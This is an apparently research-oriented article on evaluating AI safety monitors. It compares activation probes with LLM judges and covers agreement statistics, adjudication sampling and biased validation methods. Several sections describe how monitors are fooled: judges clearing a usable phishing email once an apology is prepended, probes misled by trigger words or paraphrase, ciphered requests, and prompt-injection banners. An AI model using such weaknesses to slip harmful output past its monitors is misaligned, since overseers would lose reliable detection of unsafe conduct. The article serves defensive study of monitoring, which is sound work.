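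Filtering the test cases can greatly inflate an evaluator's score. The Claude judge's F1 was 0.32 on all the test cases and 0.999 on the filtered ones, although none of its verdicts changed. It flagged a quarter of all responses, and most of those flags were false alarms according to the reference labels. The filter removed these false alarms because too few of the other evaluators had flagged the same responses. The paper notes that every judge has a precision of 1.000 on this subset by construction.

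The small classifiers also did much better on the filtered cases. Jeon and colleagues take this as a sign that noisy labels limited the classifiers' performance more than their architecture did. This is weak evidence, because cases that divide seven evaluators are often hard to classify, so removing them makes the test easier as well as cleaning up the labels.

A comparison in the paper's appendix is more informative because it keeps the test cases fixed and apparently changes only the training data. On the filtered cases, training on filtered labels raised Ettin-150M's F1 from 0.80 to 0.85 but lowered its AUC slightly, from 0.988 to 0.978. Ettin-400M changed in the same way. Cleaner training labels seem to have changed how many cases the classifiers flagged without improving how they ranked them.

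### Judges against human labels

Two judges can agree and both be wrong, so researchers also check judges against people. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues report in a summary of their study of high-stakes conversations that human labels matched GPT-4o's 86.7% of the time, while human annotators matched each other 77.6% of the time. If half the checked cases were high-stakes, as in the study's test sets, those figures correspond to kappas of about 0.73 and 0.55.

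Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Risk*, found the same pattern with more detailed labels. They studied models that write out their reasoning before answering, and used two LLM judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Flash 3, to score both the reasoning and the final response. Each text received a score from 1 to 5 on each of 20 safety principles, and a 4 or 5 counted as unsafe. Three people scored 80 of the texts in the same way. The table gives average kappas on the unsafe label:

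| | Judge and human | Human and human | Judge and judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final responses | 0.741 | 0.683 | 0.748 |
| Reasoning | 0.708 | 0.623 | 0.717 |

The check produced 1,600 scores from each annotator, but scores for the same text aren't independent, so the sample is closer to 80 than to 1,600. The lead of 0.06 for final responses could easily be due to chance, so it is safer to conclude that the judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another.

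A judge that agrees with human annotators more than they agree with each other may only be closer to the middle of the range of opinion, not more accurate than a typical annotator. Suppose two annotators rank all cases identically, but one flags the worst 30% and the other the worst 50%. A judge that flags the worst 40% disagrees with each of them on 10% of cases, while they disagree with each other on 20%. The judge has the best agreement in the group, but these numbers don't show whether 30%, 40% or 50% is the right share to flag.

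Human disagreement also limits how closely a probe can be expected to match human labels. If trained annotators reach a kappa of 0.68 with one another on a set of texts, a probe that reaches 0.65 with one of them does about as well as another annotator would. A kappa well above 0.68 would suggest that the probe had learned that annotator's habits.

### Why a balanced check overstates agreement

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) used GPT-5-mini to rate how harmful a model's responses were on a scale from 0 to 100, and counted anything above 50 as harmful. To check these labels, one person labelled 500 of the responses, 250 that GPT-5-mini had labelled harmful and 250 that it had labelled clean. The person's labels matched GPT-5-mini's on 90.6% of them, for a kappa of 0.81.

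Half of this sample was harmful by the judge's label. In the study's main test, the figure for the original model was 7.63%, even though the researchers had chosen prompts that tended to trigger harmful responses. In ordinary traffic it would be lower still. What happens to kappa at those rates depends on which way the 47 disagreements in the sample ran:

| Direction of the 47 disagreements | Kappa in the sample | Kappa if the judge flags 7.63% | Kappa if the judge flags 1% |
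|---|---|---|---|
| All false alarms by the judge | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Half false alarms, half misses | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| All misses by the judge | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.08 |

(The calculation takes the human's labels as correct and assumes that the judge's flagged and cleared responses are wrong as often as in the sample.)

Misses matter so much because the sample contains equal numbers of flagged and cleared responses, while the judge flags only 7.63% of all responses, or one for about every 12 it clears. Each miss that the human found among the 250 cleared responses therefore represents about 12 times as many real cases as each false alarm. The balanced sample slightly understates kappa if the judge misses almost nothing, but overstates it by a wide margin with even a moderate share of misses. Separate counts of misses and false alarms could show which is the case, but the overall agreement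 of 90.6% can't.

Drawing half the sample from the flagged responses is still a sensible design. If the judge flags 1% of traffic, a random sample of 500 would contain only about five flagged responses, far too few to estimate how many flags are false alarms.

Li and colleagues report kappas that may not carry over to live traffic. They balanced their 80 texts across types of failure, defined by the judges' own scores, but severe violations were rare in the full data.

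### Training and testing on the same judge

If the same judge labels both the training data and the test data, a high score shows that the probe reproduces the judge's verdicts. If the judge makes random mistakes, nothing in the text predicts them, so a linear probe with enough training examples can't learn them and can end up more accurate than the labels it trained on. But if the judge always marks scam instructions as safe, the probe will learn to do the same. Testing on the same judge's labels therefore lowers the probe's score when it corrects a random mistake and raises it when it repeats a consistent one.

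McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may have learned GPT-4o's particular interpretation of "high-stakes" rather than a broader one, since GPT-4o supplied all their labels. They still consider the approach valid because of the human check and because GPT-4o's labels correlated with some independently identified dangerous behaviours.

The human check is the better of the two arguments. It makes it unlikely that the probes learned a concept specific to GPT-4o that people wouldn't recognise. But people and GPT-4o disagreed on more than one case in eight, while the probe and the best prompted judge were only 0.013 apart in mean AUC, so human labels could plausibly change which of them scored higher. The correlation with dangerous behaviours shows that the labels track something real, but it doesn't help with the cases on which GPT-4o and people disagree.

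The circularity affects some of the study's comparisons more than others. The fine-tuned language models also learned from GPT-4o's labels, so training on those labels gave the probe no advantage over them. It may have given the probe an advantage over the prompted judges, but the best of these still beat the probe, so the circularity casts little doubt on that result. The finding that the probe roughly matched prompted judges of 8 to 12 billion parameters is less certain, because part of the probe's score may come from having learned patterns specific to GPT-4o's labels.

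A probe trained on a judge's labels may not have the same cutoff as the judge. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes consistently underestimated the stakes relative to GPT-4o. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, such a probe would tend to flag fewer cases than the judge.

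## What the cases of disagreement reveal

In the example from the opening section, the probe alone flagged 95 prompts and the judge alone flagged 10. Kappa treats all 105 disagreements alike, but they can have different causes. The probe and the judge may have measured different things. A score may have been close to a threshold, or the written policy may not settle the case. An alarming word may have misled the probe, and a reassuring phrase or a missing part of the conversation may have misled the judge. Each cause has its own test, which usually involves changing the text or the judge's prompt slightly and running the evaluators again.

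### Different questions

"Is this conversation unsafe?" can mean at least three things:

| Conversation | Is the request harmful? | Is the response harmful? | Does the model refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, model refuses | yes | no | yes |
| Harmful request, model complies | yes | yes | no |
| Harmless request that sounds alarming, model refuses | no | no | yes |
| Harmless medical question, model gives a dangerous dose | no | yes | no |

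A probe for harmful requests and a judge of responses will disagree on every harmful request that the model refuses, even if neither makes a mistake. If the model refuses most such requests, these cases can outnumber the real errors.

What a probe detects can depend on which token it reads. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) compared activations at two places in a chat prompt. At the end of the user's instruction, the activations clustered by whether the instruction was harmful. At the end of the formatting tokens that follow it, they clustered by whether the model refused. The two groupings didn't always correlate strongly. Removing the formatting tokens also reduced Llama 3 8B's refusal rate on harmful instructions from 96% to 59%. A probe on the last token of a chat prompt may therefore detect refusal more than harm, and it would then miss the harmful requests that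 the model is about to answer.

The same problem arises with agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi asked whether readings of a model's internals identify a harmful action before the model takes it, or only reflect the prompt and the situation. They tested three methods on three model families and reported negative results for all three. A probe that detects situations inviting a harmful action will disagree with a judge that scores actions whenever the model is in such a situation but does not take the harmful action.

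To test whether a probe and a judge disagree only because they were given different questions, researchers can ask the judge the probe's question. If the probe's training labels described requests, they can show the judge the request alone and ask whether it is harmful. If the judge now flags a case that only the probe flagged before, the difference in questions explains the disagreement.

### Close calls and unclear policies

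When a probe's score is close to its threshold, a tiny change can reverse the verdict. Rewording a case several times without changing its meaning tests whether this is happening. If the scores fall on both sides of the threshold, the original verdict deserves little weight.

LLM judges also have close calls. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 judges which of two responses was safer, then repeated the run with identical inputs. They set the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, to zero, but GPT-4 Turbo still changed 5.7% of its verdicts and Llama 3 70B changed 4.2%. They attribute this to small numerical differences between runs, which can change a verdict only if the judge rates the two responses almost equally. A verdict that changes on a rerun is therefore a close call, even if the judge's explanation sounds confident.

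A case can also be far from both thresholds and still have no agreed answer. For example, a policy might forbid instructions for self-harm but allow medical information, and a user might ask what dose of a common painkiller is fatal. Two trained people can test for a gap in the policy by labeling the case separately and naming the clause they relied on. If they disagree and each can cite a clause, someone has to amend the policy before anyone can call either evaluator wrong. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes did worse on the conceptually ambiguous datasets, where human annotators also agreed less. Some of the apparent probe errors on those datasets may come from a gap in the definition of "high-stakes".

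People and judges may also apply different policies. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's annotators had training, a detailed rubric and many examples, while the judges had much less guidance. The judges agreed with the annotators' majority vote on only 62% to 71% of pairs, and on less than 60% of the pairs about self-harm. Rerunning the judges with the full rubric would show how much of the disagreement comes from the instructions.

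### Probes that react to surface words

McKenzie and colleagues wrote prompts by hand to mislead their attention probe. In one, someone had picked up a food delivery through emergency exit doors and asked whether this was very wrong. The probe classified the prompt as high-stakes, but switched to low-stakes when the researchers deleted the word "emergency".

Harmless-sounding words can also lead a probe to miss a real danger. The probe missed prompts that advocated "responsible money laundering" and one about a jammer. In the jammer prompt, the attention probe gave the word "jammer" a high score but put the largest weights on "research" and "purposes", so the total score was low.

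The researchers had tried to prevent such shortcuts by removing training examples whose label depended too much on words like "minor" or "trivial". They found these examples with a classifier that only counts words. The remaining errors come from prompts designed to cause them, so they don't show how often a probe makes such mistakes on ordinary text.

*The Illusion of Intent*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, argues that linear probes for malicious intent do little more than count keywords. The probes it examined had an AUC of 1.0. After the researchers removed the most predictive words, AUC fell below 0.10 on several models. Random scores would give 0.5, so the remaining text must still have moved the probes' scores, but in the wrong direction. The drop shows that the probes depended strongly on the removed words, but not how they would rank natural prompts that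 never contained those words.

A deletion test is easier to interpret with a control. The 2026 audit in which two judges had a kappa of zero included a control when testing its monitoring-awareness probe, which had an AUC of 1.00. Removing a single tag from the prompt reduced the AUC to 0.50, but removing a random passage of the same length hardly changed it. The probe must therefore have relied on the tag, since damage to the prompt can't explain the drop.

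Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained classifiers on the last token's activations to separate malicious prompts from ordinary ones. Accuracy on held-out prompts from the same datasets was above 98%. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content with something harmless but keep the phrasing, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The classifiers correctly called only 8% to 37% of the new prompts benign. When GPT-4o also paraphrased the harmless versions to remove the typical phrasing of an attack, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The classifiers had evidently learned how malicious prompts are usually phrased.

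Wang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on counts of words and short word sequences. Its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was usually above 95%, which they take as a sign that the probes may rely on the same surface patterns. This is weaker evidence than the bread test, because a test that can be passed by counting words can't distinguish a probe that counts words from one that detects meaning.

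### Matched pairs and text-only baselines

Text-only baselines and matched pairs are two controls that address this weakness. A text-only baseline is a classifier trained on the same examples as the probe but using only the text, usually as word counts. Only the probe's lead over this baseline is evidence that the probe detects more than wording. Matched pairs are harder for the baseline to classify because the two prompts in a pair share their alarming words but differ in meaning. XSTest, a collection of 450 prompts, includes pairs such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?"

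*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* uses both controls. The study split XSTest into eight groups of related prompts, trained on seven and tested on the eighth, so the classifiers were tested on a kind of pair they had not seen in training. The best text-only baseline, which counted sequences of three to five characters, had an AUC of 0.728. The probes on four base models had AUCs from 0.878 to 0.931.

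The 2026 audit found an even larger gap when it tested a probe for refusal on harmful and harmless prompts that shared trigger words. The probe's AUC was 0.97, compared with 0.59 for text statistics. The auditor had picked the best of five layers on the same test, which makes 0.97 slightly optimistic but can't explain such a large gap. The model also seems to use what the probe measures, because removing the probe's direction from the model's activations cut refusals from 79% to 47%, while removing a random direction changed them by only two percentage points.

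So the claim that safety probes only count keywords is too strong. However, the probes trained on XSTest did much worse on prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench. Their AUCs ranged from 0.669 to 0.840, compared with 0.640 for the text-only baseline, and the Llama probe beat that baseline by only 0.03. The same probes flagged 0% to 3% of ordinary instructions but 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Some of those flags may be correct, because the labels come from the benchmark's own moderation process. These probes detect more than individual words, but part of what they detect is whether a prompt generally sounds harmful.

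Baselines that count words or characters are crude, so a stronger baseline makes a better control. *Structured but Silent* (2026) included sentence embeddings among its baselines. These are lists of numbers, produced by a separate model, that represent a sentence's meaning. The task was unrelated to safety: identifying which capabilities a query requires. On 220 queries with misleading wording, the probes were right about the capability in question 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for the text-only baselines.

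For prompt injection, the matched control is a harmless insertion that looks like an attack. *The Probe Detected the Banner, Not the Attack* tested a probe on an agent that looks at web pages. The probe separated pages with a malicious banner from clean pages with an AUC of 0.998. But it separated pages with a scrambled, meaningless banner from clean pages with a similar AUC, and it couldn't reliably distinguish malicious banners from the control banners. The paper doesn't conclude that the probe ignores the content altogether, but a judge that reads the banner would probably disagree with this probe about many harmless banners.

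Technical vocabulary causes similar errors. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes probes that score a text as it arrives and flag legitimate biology questions because of a few sensitive terms. It proposes training the probe to flag a text only when several parts of it contain evidence of harmful intent.

Two edits can test whether a surface word caused the error in a single case. The first replaces the suspicious word but keeps the meaning, for example by changing "kill a process" to "stop a process". The second keeps the word but changes the meaning, as in the XSTest pair. If the probe relies on the word, its score will change a lot after the first edit and very little after the second.

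### Judges misled by wording or missing context

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant ran the same kind of test on judges. They collected 2,303 pairs of responses to 576 prompts about misinformation, child sexual abuse material, self-harm, toxicity and sexually explicit content. In the first test, they paired each response with a copy that opened with an apology and a claim that the chatbot couldn't respond. The copy was otherwise identical, including any harmful content, so the right answer was always a tie. They measured how much more often a judge chose the apologetic copy than the original.

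The second test was closer to normal use. It compared the responses of two models, with the apology added to all of one model's responses, and measured how this changed that model's win rate. It also measured the effect of swapping the order of the two responses.

| Judge | Preference for the apologetic copy | Change in win rate from an apology | Change in win rate from coming first |
|---|---|---|---|
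| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | 15 | −4 |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 13 | −15 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | 10 | −29 |
| Llama 3 70B | 66 | 6 | 18 |
| Mistral Large | 39 | 1 | −12 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 1 | 13 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | 0 |

(All figures are percentage points. A negative number means that the judge was biased against the apologetic or first response.)

GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic copy in at least 97% of cases. The effect was much smaller when the two responses were not copies of each other, presumably because the judges then had other differences to consider. Other changes mattered less in this second test. Longer wording shifted win rates by at most about two points, and a fake source lowered them by up to eight.

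These judges were models from 2023 and 2024 choosing between two responses. A judge that evaluates a single response has no order effect, and an apology may sway it less. But newer judges are also sensitive to wording. As described in the previous section, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave inconsistent verdicts on reworded responses.

A check against human labels may not expose this weakness. If most safe responses in the check contain an apology, a judge that looks for apologies will agree with people most of the time. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that the judges that agreed best with humans weren't necessarily the hardest to mislead. A probe trained on such a judge's labels could learn to rely on apologies too, and nobody would find the errors the two share by studying where they disagree.

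Researchers can test a particular case by deleting the apology or other suspicious phrase and running the judge again. If the verdict changes although the harmful content is the same, the wording caused the judge's error.

Missing context can look like the same kind of error. Activations at the latest message reflect everything in the model's input, including earlier messages and hidden instructions from the developer, but a judge may see only the latest exchange. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to users in distress, therefore scores each message with all the messages before it as context. Some patterns, such as a user's growing dependence on the chatbot, develop gradually and don't appear in any one message. The test for missing context is to give the judge the model's entire input and see whether the verdict changes.

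### Does the probe detect something the judge cannot?

When a probe flags a conversation that looks harmless to the judge, it is tempting to conclude that the probe has found something that isn't in the text. Gao gives an argument against this. Let O be everything that an outside reader can see, A the activations, and Y the correct answer. The model computes its activations from its input by a fixed function f, so if O includes the whole input,

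A = f(O)

I(Y; A | O) = 0

The second line means that the activations provide no information about Y beyond what O provides. Any probe h on the activations is also a rule on the text, because h(A) = h(f(O)). An ideal reader of the text could apply the same rule, so it could do at least as well as the probe.

The argument requires two conditions. First, O must include everything the model received. If the judge isn't given a tool's output or the developer's instructions, the activations can contain information that the judge lacks. Gao says that any such omission must be part of the claim. Second, the ideal reader must be able to calculate f, which takes the monitored model's weights and a lot of computation. This second condition matters most when the question is whether this particular model will refuse, because the answer depends on those weights, while whether a request is harmful does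 not.

Real judges overlook things, are swayed by apologies and don't have the monitored model's weights. A judge that had never learned a cipher, for example, might see only gibberish where a reader who knew the cipher could find a harmful request. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* reports that probes trained on base models still worked after fine-tuning had taught the models to use character-level ciphers, with AUCs of up to 0.9885.

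Gao's refusal test, described earlier, shows that activations can help in practice. Its text monitor was already fairly strong, combining word features with forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model given the same prompt. Some test requests had also appeared in the training data, but on the 762 that hadn't, adding activations still raised the catch rate at the 5% setting from 62% to 71%.

Activations also helped on high-stakes inputs, but the text monitor there used only word features, so that gain doesn't show what a good judge would have missed. Activations didn't help predict whether an agent would obey a malicious instruction. At the 5% setting, the text monitor caught two of the 38 positive cases and the combined monitor caught one. Whether a probe adds anything depends on the task and how good the text monitor is.

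To settle a particular case, an evaluator can first give the judge everything the model received. If the judge still clears it, the evaluator can ask a stronger judge or a careful human a narrow question, such as whether the message contains a coded request. If either finds one, the evidence was in the text and the first judge missed it. If the disagreement is about what the model will do, the evaluator can run the model several times to see what it does.

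A probe may be right to flag a case even if nobody finds a problem in the text, but one correct flag could be luck. Many cases that the judge cleared after seeing the full input would be better evidence. Suppose the model later misbehaved in 40 of 200 such cases that the probe flagged, but in only 4 of 200 similar cases that it didn't flag. The probe would then be using information that this judge missed. To show that judges in general can't extract that information from the text, stronger judges would have to miss it too.

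### Six disagreements worked through

The following cases are invented. The probe was trained on labels for harmful requests, and it scores the whole conversation up to the end of the user's latest message. The judge reads only the latest message and the response, and decides whether the response breaks the policy. Both have a threshold of 0.5.

| Case | Probe's score | Judge's p(YES) |
|---|---|---|
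| User asks how to kill a child process that won't exit, and the model explains | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| User asks for a phishing email, and the model apologises, then writes it | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| User asks how to build a pipe bomb, and the model refuses | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| User asks how long until "he" stops noticing the taste, and the model says a few days | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| User asks for the fatal dose of a painkiller, and the model gives it with a helpline number | 0.24 | 0.81 |
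| User asks for an angry letter to a landlord, and the model writes it | 0.53 | 0.10 |

In each of the first four cases, the probe's score is high and the judge's is low, so the scores don't show that the cases have different causes.

The probe gives a question containing "kill a child process" almost the same score as a matched question about killing a person, which scores 0.95. Changing the phrase to "stop a subprocess" lowers the score to 0.08. The probe reacted to the words, and the judge's label was correct.

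In the phishing email case, the judge gives a p(YES) of 0.98 when it sees only the request and is asked whether it is harmful. Its p(YES) for the response is only 0.22, even though the response contains a usable phishing email. The judge was therefore wrong about the response, and the disagreement isn't just a result of the two evaluators answering different questions. Deleting the apology raises p(YES) for the response to 0.95, so the apology caused the error.

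In the pipe bomb case, the judge flags the request with a p(YES) of 0.99 when given the request alone. The response is a plain refusal, which doesn't break the policy, so the probe and the judge were both right.

In the taste case, the probe and the judge disagreed because the probe had access to more of the conversation. The user had earlier described putting sedatives in a flatmate's tea, and the judge's p(YES) rises to 0.97 when it is given the full conversation. Without that context, the case looks like the best candidate for a hidden signal, because nothing in the latest exchange is obviously dangerous.

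Two trained reviewers read the policy separately and disagree about a response on painkillers. One flags it under the rule on self-harm, and the other passes it under the rule on medical information. Neither reviewer is wrong, because the policy doesn't specify which rule takes priority.

**Landlord.** The request is borderline for the probe, whose scores range from 0.41 to 0.58 across five rewordings, while the judge's p(YES) stays below 0.15. The letter contains no threats and the reviewers find it acceptable, so the probe's flag was a false positive by a small margin.

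A study that used the judge's verdicts as reference labels would count all six cases as probe errors. The tests confirm only two of these errors, the child process and the letter. The tests also suggest different fixes: matched pairs in the probe's training data for the first case, an instruction in the judge's prompt to disregard apologies for the second, the full conversation for the fourth and a clearer policy for the fifth. The pipe-bomb case requires no change to either evaluator, but it shouldn't count as a disagreement.

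## Deciding which evaluator to trust

An operator choosing between a probe and a judge needs to know how often each is wrong, and finding out why they disagree about one case doesn't show that. Measuring error rates requires labels from some other source. The most direct is adjudication, in which people label chosen cases by a written policy without seeing either verdict.

### Adjudicating a sample from every cell

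Take the 60/40/40/860 table again. A simple random sample of 200 of its 1,000 cases would contain about 172 that neither evaluator flagged and only about eight of each kind of disagreement. Sampling each cell separately makes better use of the adjudicators' time:

1. Sort the cases into the four cells.
2. Draw a random sample from each cell, or take the whole cell if it is small.
3. Remove the verdicts, scores and explanations, and shuffle the sampled cases together. An adjudicator who knows which cell a case came from also knows both verdicts.
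4. Have two people label each case separately, and a third settle any differences.
5. Multiply the share of unsafe cases in each cell's sample by the size of the cell.

Suppose the adjudicators label every case that at least one evaluator flagged, and one in ten of the rest:

| Cell | Cases | Labelled | Unsafe in sample | Estimated unsafe in cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 60 | 60 | 57 | 57 |
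| Only the probe flags | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Only the judge flags | 40 | 40 | 25 | 25 |
| Neither flags | 860 | 86 | 1 | 10 |

The estimated total is 102 unsafe cases, so

judge's TPR = (57 + 25) / 102 = 0.80

probe's TPR = (57 + 10) / 102 = 0.66

The judge wrongly flagged 18 (3 + 15) of the 898 safe cases, a false positive rate of 2.0%. The probe wrongly flagged 33 (3 + 30), or 3.7%.

Skipping the 860 cases that neither evaluator flagged would raise the TPRs to 0.89 for the judge and 0.73 for the probe, because the unsafe cases that both missed would be left out of the total, which would be 92. The same problem arises in medicine. Walter, in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity When Disease Confirmation Is Limited*, notes that usually only people with at least one positive result get the confirmatory procedure. Skipping these cases doesn't change the ranking, since the judge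 catches 82 unsafe cases and the probe catches 67, whatever the total.

The estimate for the "neither" cell is also the least certain in the table. With one unsafe case in a sample of 86, the 95% confidence interval for the whole cell runs from 1 to about 50 unsafe cases, so the judge's TPR could be anywhere from 0.88 down to 0.58. If the adjudicators labelled 430 of these cases and found five unsafe, the TPR range would narrow to 0.85 to 0.74.

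Unsafe conversations that both evaluators miss are even harder to count in live traffic. Suppose both evaluators leave 98,000 of 100,000 conversations unflagged, and adjudicators find nothing unsafe in a sample of 300 of these. Up to 1% of the unflagged conversations, or 980, could still be unsafe, which may be more than the two evaluators caught together. Sampling more heavily from cases that scored just under a threshold helps improve the estimate, as long as each case is weighted by the inverse of its chance of selection.

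### What the disagreements show by themselves

The probe alone flagged 40 cases, of which 10 were unsafe, so the judge was right in the other 30. The judge alone flagged another 40, of which 25 were unsafe, so the probe was right in the other 15. In total, the judge was right in 55 of the 80 disagreements and the probe in 25.

McNemar's test measures how surprising that split would be if each evaluator were equally likely to be right about a disputed case:

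χ² = (55 − 25)² / (55 + 25) = 11.25

With one degree of freedom, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about once in 1,200 tries. The test leaves out cases where the evaluators agree because both are right or both are wrong, so these cases can't show which evaluator is more accurate.

McNemar's test can also be run separately on each kind of error. This matters because an evaluator can make fewer errors overall by avoiding false alarms while missing more of the unsafe cases. Among the disputed unsafe cases, the judge caught 25 and the probe 10 (p ≈ 0.01). Among the disputed safe cases, the judge correctly passed 30 and the probe 15 (p ≈ 0.03). *Diagnostic accuracy of LiquidArray MTB-XDR VER1.0*, a study of a tuberculosis test, used McNemar's test in this way to compare two methods of extracting DNA.

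The disagreements show which evaluator is more accurate at the current thresholds, but not whether either performs well. Suppose the adjudicators had found the same labels in the disputed cells, but only 20 unsafe cases among the 60 that both evaluators flagged and an estimated 100 among the 860 that neither flagged. McNemar's test would give the same result, but the judge's TPR would be 45/155, or 0.29, and the probe's would be 0.19.

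### Why rechecking only the disagreements flatters a classifier

A common shortcut is to start with the judge's verdicts as reference labels, recheck only the cases where the probe disagrees, and correct the label wherever the recheck supports the probe. In diagnostic testing, this is called discrepant resolution. The FDA, which regulates medical tests in the US, singles it out in its statistical guidance on diagnostic studies, which aims to identify inappropriate ways of reporting results.

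Rechecking by coin toss shows the flaw. Against the judge's labels in the 60/40/40/860 table, the probe has a TPR of 60/100 = 0.60 and an FPR of 40/900 = 4.4%. If a coin toss settles each of the 80 disagreements, the result matches the probe, on average, in 20 of the cases it flagged alone and 20 of the cases it passed alone. The probe's TPR then rises to 80/100 = 0.80 and its FPR halves to 2.2%, even though the tosses carry no information about the cases. The rates improve because only disagreements are rechecked, so the recheck can remove apparent probe errors but can't add any.

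Careful adjudicators reduce the bias but don't remove it. With the labels from the worked example, rechecking only the disagreements gives a TPR of 70/95 = 0.74 for the probe and 0.89 for the judge. Full adjudication gives 0.66 and 0.80.

The effect can be large in published work. *Verification of the ProPneumo-1 assay for the simultaneous detection of Mycoplasma pneumoniae* evaluated a test for two bacteria that cause pneumonia. For one of them, *Chlamydophila pneumoniae*, the test at first had a sensitivity (TPR) of 91% and a specificity (1 − FPR) of 96%. After the researchers retested the discordant specimens with another method, both figures were 100%. (The second table also has one specimen fewer than the first, and more positives than three retests could have produced, so something else must have changed as well.)

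Rechecking disagreements is still useful for finding out what went wrong. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* shows how to do this safely. It reports the results of additional independent tests on discordant specimens but leaves the sensitivity and specificity unchanged.

### Human annotators as the yardstick

Adjudication produces one label per case, which works well when trained people give the same answer. When they often disagree, a TPR of 0.80 is hard to interpret, because a competent person might also score 0.80 against the majority label. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes testing instead whether a judge represents a group of annotators at least as well as one of its members does.

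The test needs at least three annotators, and 50 to 100 cases are usually enough. It leaves out one annotator at a time. On each case, it compares how many of the remaining annotators the judge agrees with and how many the excluded person agrees with. Let ρ_J be the share of cases on which the judge does at least as well as that person, and ρ_H the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both. The judge beats the annotator if a statistical test supports

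ρ_J > ρ_H − ε

where ε is an allowance for the judge's lower cost. It passes overall if it beats at least half of the annotators, after a correction for running several tests. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for skilled workers and 0.1 for crowd workers.

The size of that allowance can change the result. Suppose that on 100 cases the judge does better than an annotator on 12, worse on 15 and equally well on 73, so ρ_J = 0.85 and ρ_H = 0.88. The one-sided p-value is about 0.01 with ε at 0.15, but about 0.09 with ε at 0.1, where the judge fails against that annotator.

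Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. On nine, at least one model passed with some style of prompt. Results also varied within datasets. One dataset contains ratings of the emotional support that chatbots gave to queer teenagers, covering ten aspects, and every model failed on four of them.

When unsafe cases are rare, a judge that never flags anything can easily pass the test. If one case in 100 is unsafe, this judge ties with a typical annotator on the other 99. Something similar happened on a dataset of text summaries, where annotators gave the top score for consistency 89% of the time. The only model to pass on that aspect was Mistral-7B, whose scores were skewed in the same way. The paper suggests giving rare labels more weight, which seems essential for safety data.

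Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, avoid most of this problem with a chance-corrected measure, Krippendorff's alpha. Their test repeatedly resamples the cases, draws three human labels for each, and replaces one of the three with the judge's label. The judge passes if, in at least 95% of the resamples,

alpha with the judge − alpha without it + 0.1 × (1 − alpha without it) > 0

The judge may increase the annotators' disagreement by up to 10%. The annotators don't all have to label the same cases, which suits crowdsourced data. About 100 cases are often enough.

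Judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with a standard prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each combination. Safety data were among the harder cases. On DICES-350, a collection of safety ratings for conversations, alpha among the human raters was only 0.20, and ten of the eleven models lowered it. No model passed on a hate-speech dataset.

Passing the test is also weaker evidence for a judge when humans agree less, because the allowance grows with their disagreement. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass when human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when alpha is below 0.2.

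Both tests use only labels, so they can be applied to a probe's verdicts with the same annotations used for the judge's. However, a probe may fail only because its operator deliberately set a low threshold.

### Estimating error rates without trusted labels

Sometimes nobody can supply trusted labels, and the only data are the two evaluators' verdicts. One table of verdicts isn't enough to recover the error rates. Its four shares add up to 1, so it provides only three independent numbers, but there are five unknowns: the base rate, and a TPR and an FPR for each evaluator.

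Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that a second population closes the gap. If the same two tests are run on two groups with different base rates, there are six independent numbers. The unknowns are the four error rates and two base rates, which also makes six. In general, R raters and S populations provide (2^R − 1) × S numbers for 2R + S unknowns:

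| Raters | Populations | Independent numbers | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 1 | 15 | 9 |

Their example used two skin tests for tuberculosis, on 555 people in a school district and 1,322 in a sanatorium. The model estimated base rates of 2.7% and 71.7% for the two groups, and estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of infections. Those miss rates are close to the 3.0% and 3.3% that a separate study had found in 362 patients with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis.

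*Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) applies the method to machine-learning classifiers. For a probe and a judge, the two populations might be ordinary chats and chats from accounts with past violations. But the method assumes that each evaluator has the same error rates in both populations, and probes often don't, as their uneven results across datasets show.

The other assumption is independence. Among unsafe cases, the probe must be equally likely to flag a case whether or not the judge flagged it, and the same must hold among safe cases. Hui and Walter considered this reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. A probe trained on the judge's labels does not have a basis unrelated to the judge's.

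An extreme case shows what goes wrong. Let the judge have a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 2%. The probe has learned to imitate it, and flags 95% of whatever the judge flags and 1% of whatever the judge passes, whether or not the judge was right. Given enough data, the Hui–Walter model would return these estimates:

| | True TPR | Estimated TPR | True FPR | Estimated FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
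| Probe | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

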